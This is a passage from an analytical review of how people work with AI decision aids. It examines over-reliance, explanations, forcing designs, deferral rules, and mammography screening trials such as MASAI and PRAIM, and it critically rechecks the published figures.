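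Collins couldn't tell whether the AI alone would also win on the score that includes confidence, but it probably would. If that score falls linearly with distance from the right answer, a recruiter who copied the stronger AI and always chose "extremely confident" would have scored 8.65, and one who did the same with the weaker AI would have scored 7.75. Both scores are higher than either team's.

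Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the change in people's behaviour. Recruiters read in their instructions that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". A more cautious description of the stronger AI might have kept recruiters alert without making the AI less accurate. He suspects that the difference in decisions wouldn't replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

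The paper also reports that recruiters followed the stronger AI's recommendation 74% of the time and the weaker one's 53%. If following means making the same decision as the AI, the second figure is barely possible. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75% of the time, and so was the AI itself. To agree with it only 53% of the time, they would have had to catch about 95% of its mistakes while overruling nearly a third of its correct answers. People who scored 72% unaided are unlikely to be that good at spotting errors, so the measure may count something narrower than agreement.

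The experiment gives some reason to expect that people will be more attentive when they use a middling algorithm, but very little evidence that they will make better decisions. An employer who already had the stronger algorithm would have gained nothing measurable by giving recruiters the weaker one. Extra attention could help more where people know things that the AI doesn't, or where a rare mistake is disastrous, but this task tested neither situation.

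### Do people lose the skill they stop using?

Over-reliance could also do damage that lasts after the AI is switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

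The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after AI was introduced. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

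If the AI caused the drop, it also distorted the usual measure of augmentation, which compares doctors using AI with unaided doctors. In the later period, doctors using the AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was 2.9 points above the unaided rate of 22.4% in the same period but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had been using AI.

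A change in patients could explain the drop in detection. When Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long they spent looking.

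The 25.3% detection rate in assisted examinations is a reason for suspicion. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the doctors' skill had both stayed the same, assisted examinations should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients, but they found fewer than unaided examinations had before. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined by more than the AI could make up for. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the unaided rate would have fallen without any loss of skill.

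The decline was also oddly fast. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time didn't affect their results because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the AI eroded those skills in that time. They also suggest that doctors who are used to an AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which fits the timing better. They cite an experiment in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers merely because they expected an AI to help.

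A lapse of attention and a loss of skill would look the same in these data, but they have different consequences for a hospital. Attention might return within days if the AI broke down, while a lost skill would need retraining. Doctors who train with an AI may never acquire the skill, and a study of 19 experienced doctors provides no evidence about them. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for periods with and without the AI. Such a trial could show whether detection falls when the AI is introduced and how quickly it recovers once the AI is removed.

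## Which ways of working together improve the result?

Most designs researchers have tested change how often people follow an AI, but don't make people much better at choosing when to follow it. If the AI is more accurate than the people using it, following it more often raises their accuracy, but only towards the AI's own. The most promising designs make the AI's answers easier to check, or tell people which cases it tends to get wrong.

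### Explanations

Many AI systems give a reason with each answer. A program that judges whether a product review is positive might highlight the words that led to its answer. Designers hope that a wrong answer will come with a bad reason, and that people will notice the bad reason.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on people recruited online. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people.

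On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which is synergy. They scored 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The other two tasks also showed synergy and no significant gain from explanations, even when a person had written them. Participants learned the right answer after every item, so a lack of outcome feedback can't be why explanations didn't help.

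The averages combine opposite effects. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

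They also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its unsure answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. On the reviews, 18 of the 25 answers the AI was least sure of were right, so people needed to pick out the seven wrong ones rather than distrust them all. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the same trade-off in other studies, where explanations that contrast the AI's answer with an alternative reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

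Explanations looked more helpful in earlier studies because those studies tested AI that was more accurate than people. In one income-prediction study that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone scored 65%, the AI alone 75% and the team 73%. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that when the AI is more accurate, an explanation can raise the team's score just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

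*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of tasks where people chose between set options. People with an AI that explained its answers did better than unaided people (Hedges' g = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only slightly better than people with an AI that gave no explanations (g = 0.09, 0.01 to 0.16), a gain of about one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Even that may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies Haag rated most at risk of bias but 0.05 in those least at risk, and chance could explain the 0.05.

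Haag compared explanations that show which features of a case mattered most, similar cases, or what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The three types didn't differ significantly. All of them describe how the model reached its answer, which may not help a person decide whether the answer is right. A doctor can learn that an AI relied on a patch in the left lung and still not know whether the patch is pneumonia.

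### Does it help when a language model shows its reasoning?

Language models can explain their reasoning in ordinary sentences, a format Haag did not compare. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this format with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows how often doctors gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. It gives a range where the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

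| What the doctors saw | AI alone | Gain over doctors without AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2).

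Some of that difference probably comes from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave a bare diagnosis, and one case is worth up to five points. The doctors who saw the reasoning still scored higher after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI was right. But the format made no significant difference in the cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Doctors scored 94% on those cases with the reasoning and 96% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

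The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors spot the AI's mistakes. That fits the comparison with the list but not the one with the bare diagnosis, since doctors followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, doctors still gave that diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when both were right. If they had judged the diagnosis by the reasoning, they should have given it less often when the reasoning was wrong.

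The list of five diagnoses may have done harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see it as complete and stop thinking of others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of doctors, whatever the format.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone when it lets the person verify the answer quickly. For example, if an AI advises against penicillin because of an allergic reaction recorded in 2019, a doctor can check the record. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they asked the model for quotations from the story.

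*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which people skip checks that take too much effort.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two ways to help people judge whether an AI had answered questions about a document correctly. Some people saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both groups worked faster than people who had only the document, and neither was less accurate overall. But the explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. On answers that drew together several parts of the document, such as lists and summaries, both groups were slightly less accurate than people with only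 the document. A few passages may not show what a summary has left out.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from a large experiment with language models, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The review also describes a 400-person experiment that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

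In some high-stakes decisions, people can check little of an AI's advice. A radiologist can look again at a shadow on a scan, but a judge cannot confirm that a defendant will return to court next month, even with an explanation of the prediction. The judge can check only the facts behind it, such as the number of past arrests.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept the AI's answer. Psychologists call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. In medicine they include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

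In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and gave its reasons. In the first design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

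The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two, based on the AI being wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people using the ordinary designs, though still much less often than people without AI. But their accuracy seems to have been about five percentage points lower on the questions where the AI was right, which were three times as common. Total accuracy therefore barely changed and stayed far below the 75% that people could have reached by copying the AI.

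This tradeoff could still be worthwhile if a missed error is much more harmful than a rejected good suggestion. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over simply waiting.

The forcing designs burdened users less than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more mentally demanding. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The stronger pattern was among individuals, where those who trusted and liked their system more did worse when it was wrong.

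Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. With the forcing designs, those who enjoy it most correctly identified both the ingredient and its best replacement in 11% of answers when the AI was wrong, up from 2%. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups gained about equally in finding the ingredient alone.

Designs that force people to think have had mixed results since. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that forcing designs reduce over-reliance without making people rely on AI more appropriately. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than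 those who saw the analysis first.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

A person who knows only an AI's overall accuracy has no reason to trust it more in one case than in another. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of scans overall, but on only 58% of the one in five that show a metal implant, compared with 98% of the rest. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and who knows only the AI's overall figure, does best by accepting every answer, which scores 90%. A doctor who knows the AI's accuracy on each kind can ignore it on implant scans and score about 94%.

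*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people supervised a changing process with an AI's support. Participants who learned beforehand about a specific weakness of the AI outperformed those who didn't, particularly when the AI made a mistake, and trusted it just as much after using it. A good design should help most when the AI is wrong, because that is when people need to correct it.

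General information has a weaker record. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found no advantage in telling people how accurate the AI was at matching faces. When people saw how similar the AI judged two faces to be, they relied on the AI more but were hardly better at noticing wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people made fewer mistakes in one experiment when they were given precise figures on the AI's reliability, and in another when they were given a general warning. In a third experiment, people who received a general warning still followed wrong suggestions while they had the AI, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone.

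A description of an AI's failures has to be short to be useful. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends describing only common or serious failures, in memorable words, and telling people how to correct the AI as well as when to doubt it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that such information is more useful than technical detail about which inputs a model weighed most heavily.

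Someone has to find the AI's weakness before doctors can be warned about it. Rieger and colleagues already knew the weakness they described to participants. A hospital would need enough cases with confirmed diagnoses to discover that its AI performs poorly on scans with implants, and would have to test again after each update. The advice also helps only if the doctor is better than the AI on those cases. If the doctor in the example were right on only 50% of scans with implants, it would still be better to follow the AI, which is right on 58%.

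### What games show about cooperation

In all these designs except Rieger's, the person makes one decision at a time and the AI only advises. Games let researchers study a person and a machine that both act repeatedly and have to adjust to each other.

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues studied repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In a typical game, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, but a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. The researchers' algorithm switched between strategies according to how well each was working.

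Without communication, the algorithm often failed to establish cooperation with people, as did people with one another. The researchers then allowed *cheap talk*, messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender, such as a proposal to cooperate or a threat to retaliate. Cooperation roughly doubled in both pairings. The algorithm usually did what it had proposed, and did so more reliably than people.

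In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied partners with no conflict of interest. They used a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points together for each soup they serve. An AI trained with copies of itself did very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated human players, because it had learned routines that only its copies shared. An AI trained with a model of human play did better because it adapted to what its partner was doing. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

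Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess teams also had trouble when one partner made strong moves that the other couldn't follow up. To make adaptation more general, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents across a very large number of different kitchens. These agents worked better with real people than agents from competing methods did, which suggests that varying the task can teach general habits of cooperation.

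Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked whether people like the partners they do well with. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to build sequences of cards. Twenty-nine people played with a program that followed fixed rules and with one that had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Their scores with the two programs didn't differ significantly, but they clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally had a poor opinion of the learned one. With so few players, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores.

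### From games to diagnosis

The cheap talk result probably carries over least. In a repeated game, each player needs to know whether the other will keep its word, and a message helps them settle on cooperation. A diagnostic AI has no points to win by betraying the doctor. The doctor needs to know whether the AI's answer is true, and a promise can't establish that. Friendly or confident messages could make over-reliance worse.

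Carroll's result applies partly to medicine. The system that scores highest alone may not be the one that helps people most, so a hospital should test an AI with the staff who will use it. But the AI failed in the cooking game because its partner couldn't predict its next move and the two got in each other's way, whereas a doctor can read a diagnosis without coordinating with the AI. Players also get much faster feedback than doctors do. Carroll's gains were smaller with real people than with simulated ones, and the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did much better than real ones, so tests with simulated people may overstate how much an AI will help in medicine.

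The games are more relevant to work in which the AI takes part over time. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, imagine a radiologist talking with an AI that questions assumptions and suggests other interpretations during the work. They report no experiments on such a system, but its timing and predictability would matter much as they do in a shared kitchen. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teams in several fields, finds that performance improves when the AI fits into the steps people already take to reach a decision instead of adding a separate one.

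The clearest parallel to the gap between liking and performance comes from tasks where the AI only advises. On Bansal's law school questions, some people saw explanations written by a person, which gave arguments for two answers when the AI was unsure. Of this group, 63% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the radiology experiment, doctors found all three formats about equally helpful, although the doctors' accuracy differed between formats. A hospital that asked its doctors which of two systems they preferred would learn little about which one led to better diagnoses.

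## Is it better to divide the cases than to share each one?

Dividing the cases can work better than sharing them if the AI and the person are each better at a recognisable kind of case, and if records show which kind. In simulations on past scans, such a division often outperformed both clinicians and AI working alone. The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening tested a more cautious approach, in which the AI's scores determined how many specialists read each mammogram, but at least one specialist read every one.

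### How a deferral rule works

Deferral means sending each case either to the AI or to a person, instead of having both judge it. A rule estimates how likely each is to be right, using information available beforehand, such as the AI's confidence or the type of scan:

$$\text{send the case to the person if } h(x) - m(x) > c, \text{ and otherwise to the AI}$$

Here x is the information about the case, h(x) is the estimated chance that the person is right, and m(x) is the same for the AI. The term c is the gain in accuracy that would justify the person's time, so it is 0 if only accuracy matters. When some errors are much worse than others, a hospital can compare expected harm instead.

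In this invented example, a hospital has three kinds of chest X-ray and c is 0.

| Kind of X-ray | Share of cases | Radiologist right | AI right | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 94% | 98% | AI |
| Faint shadows | 30% | 80% | 70% | Radiologist |
| Taken at the bedside | 10% | 85% | 60% | Radiologist |
| All | 100% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 91.3% right in total |

Dividing the X-rays is more accurate than having either the AI or the radiologist read them all, and the radiologist reads only 40% of them. If the hospital wanted a gain in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points before using a radiologist's time, the AI would also read the X-rays with faint shadows. Accuracy would then be 88.3%, close to the radiologist's own, and the radiologist would read only a tenth of the X-rays.

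When cases are divided, nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI on a particular X-ray, which people find so hard when they share cases. The drawback is that the rule treats all cases of a kind alike. If it gives faint shadows to the radiologist, the radiologist will misjudge some that the AI would have gotten right. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) describes this problem, in which one decision for a whole category hands over too many of its cases or too few.

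To estimate h and m, the hospital needs past cases that include the AI's score, the judgment of someone who hadn't seen that score, and the right answer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that such data may be scarce at a new hospital whose images differ from those the AI learned from. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of expert evaluations needed for safe delegation depends on how good the AI is.

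The estimates can also go out of date. Suppose the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the AI's accuracy on clear X-rays falls from 98% to 80%. Under the old rule, the AI still reads them, so total accuracy falls to 80.5%, well below what the radiologist would achieve alone. The hospital may not notice for a long time, because no radiologist reads the clear X-rays any more. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore argues that data quality must stay high as long as such a system runs.

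### A deferral system for mammograms and tuberculosis

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that works with an existing diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in a preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC uses only the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), not the images. It uses past cases to learn at which scores clinicians were more accurate than the AI. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC typically accepts the AI's answer at very low and very high scores and defers to a clinician in between.

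Cancers are rare in screening, so the records may contain hardly any at a given score. CoDoC therefore smooths the records so that it can also learn from cases with similar scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but it helped with the smallest one.

The main test used the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

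| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI or two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| AI or two readers, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| AI or first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The AI alone did worse than two readers on both measures, but dividing the cases between the AI and the readers gave better results than the readers achieved alone. It also cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. An algorithm that is less accurate than specialists can therefore improve their results if it takes the right cases. The abstract reports 25% fewer false alarms at the same detection rate, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

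Dvijotham and colleagues also describe deferral to one reader as more accurate than two readers, for only 15% of one reader's workload. It did raise fewer false alarms, but it caught 64.4% of the cancers while the two readers caught 67.6%, a difference of about 13 women.

The tuberculosis test shows when deferral doesn't help. It used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a sputum test. All five commercial AI systems outperformed the radiologists. Deferral reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them and did nothing for the two best. Even when the researchers gave the rule an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases themselves, it barely improved on those two systems. If the person isn't more accurate than the AI at any score, a rule based on scores can't improve accuracy by deferring to the person. A clinic that pairs non-specialists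 with a strong AI could easily be in that position.

The researchers also tested a mammography AI on women from a US centre whose data it had not been trained on, and its accuracy dropped. After they retrained the deferral rule on several thousand local cases, the combination again outperformed both the AI and the local readers. So retraining can fix the kind of failure in the X-ray example, provided the hospital has local cases with known outcomes.

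All these results rely on past data. The readers had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing that an AI might take some of the cases. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already cleared the easy mammograms may read the others differently. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" for this reason. Only three of the pooled experiments divided the work in advance.

### The MASAI trial

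The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI's scores to divide radiologists' time. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

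In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist. At that rate, 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in reading work that the researchers measured.

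The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). A fall in this rate is better evidence that screening is catching dangerous cancers in time than a rise in the number of cancers found at screening, because some of those would never have caused harm.

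| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out a rise that large in interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly.

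The same interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI support prevented interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's press release, still reports a 12% reduction as a finding. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the reduction wasn't significant. The AI-supported group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

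The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported screening found 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers hadn't fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and others might never have caused harm, so later rounds will help show how much the women benefited.

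Specialists read every mammogram in every arm of the trial, so MASAI compares assisted specialists with unaided ones, usually one with AI against two without. The result is still impressive, because a second reader normally helps catch many more cancers. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used 257,671 Danish mammograms, one reader caught 63.7% of cancers and two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%. But MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks on the images and how much from reserving the second reader for high-risk women. Its radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, so it provides no evidence about trainees with AI.

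Other studies partly fill the gap by testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04). In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, AI alone caught 68.3% of cancers and the first reader 68.6%, at the same specificity. These systems found cancer roughly as well as specialists, so it is unsurprising that one specialist with AI could do the work of two.

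### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied AI in routine use. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with two radiologists reading every mammogram. The AI scored the mammograms and tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal". It also flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed this alert only after the radiologist had read the mammogram and seen nothing wrong. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI's software.

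Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. But more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM hasn't yet reported interval cancers.

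The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of women who were likely to be healthy. The AI tagged 59.4% of the mammograms in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

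Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with statistical weights that balanced the two groups for the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists. In the raw data, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and radiologists called back more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), so the study's conclusion about callbacks depends entirely on the correction. The researchers also analysed a pretend intervention in the same way and found no effect, which suggests that the weights worked. MASAI avoided the problem by assigning women at random.

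The researchers then calculated what would have happened under true deferral, if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57% and callbacks by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 of the 1,679 cancers despite a normal tag, and those would have been missed.

### The argument for separate roles

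If people make poor use of an AI's advice, a hospital might do better not to show it to them. Agarwal and colleagues explored this in simulations based on their experiment with radiologists. A policy assigned each chest X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI, based only on the AI's estimate of the chance of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The researchers priced each radiologist's reading at $10, counted a false alarm as half as costly as a missed abnormality, and varied the cost of a miss.

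When a miss cost less than $100, the policy gave nearly every case to the AI. As misses became more expensive, it used radiologists in more cases, mostly without the AI, but never in more than 51%. The AI alone did best when it predicted with high confidence that nothing was there, and radiologists alone did better than the AI when its confidence was low. Radiologists with AI were rarely the best choice, because they underweighted its evidence and double-counted what they had already seen. The AI did not save them time either. The most accurate division made fewer costly errors than radiologists alone and saved $4.90 worth of their time per patient.

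This result reflects how radiologists currently use AI. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly, the policy assigned many more cases to radiologists with AI. Good training could therefore weaken the argument for dividing the cases.

The simulations also considered one abnormality at a time. A real X-ray can show several, and if the AI's prediction is confident for one and uncertain for another, a radiologist has to look at the image anyway. The AI dates from 2019, and the researchers caution that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

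Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give a theoretical account of when separation is best. In their model, people double-count shared evidence, as the radiologists did, and the result depends on how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's:

- With little overlap, people benefit from even a weak AI, and sharing is best until the AI becomes very strong.
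- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, but a better one improves them.
- With a lot of overlap, sharing is never best. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

In every case, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The model suggests that separate roles work better for a radiologist who sees only the same image as the AI than for a doctor who has also examined the patient.

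Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three proposals. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, the radiologist could go first and leave the report to the AI, or the hospital could give some cases to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the third approach was the most promising.

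He is also a co-author of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, so the editorial isn't independent support for it. He and Topol don't recommend complete automation. They want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes and publish the results.

Radiologists with AI did well in MASAI, but that does not necessarily contradict the argument for dividing cases. MASAI compared one assisted radiologist with two unaided ones, while Agarwal and colleagues compared single radiologists with and without AI. Neither study tested whether the Swedish programme would have done even better if the AI had cleared the low-risk mammograms alone.

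### Responsibility, rare failures and lost practice

If an AI clears a mammogram by itself and the woman turns out to have cancer, no clinician will have made the decision to clear it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that full automation faces considerable legal and regulatory obstacles, and note that the tools US regulators approve usually support clinicians instead of acting alone. Eisemann and colleagues want the legal implications assessed before AI replaces a human reader.

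Requiring a clinician to sign off every case would make it clearer who is responsible, but it wouldn't guarantee a careful reading. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI's software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Among the tagged mammograms, they found about 13 cancers per 100,000, compared with 23 for radiologists using ordinary software. By a rough calculation, that difference is borderline statistically significant. The tag may have made some radiologists less careful, or they may have switched to ordinary software when a mammogram worried them.

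In the simulation of true deferral, automatic clearance would have missed 20 cancers in the AI group at the lower rate and about 36 at the higher rate.

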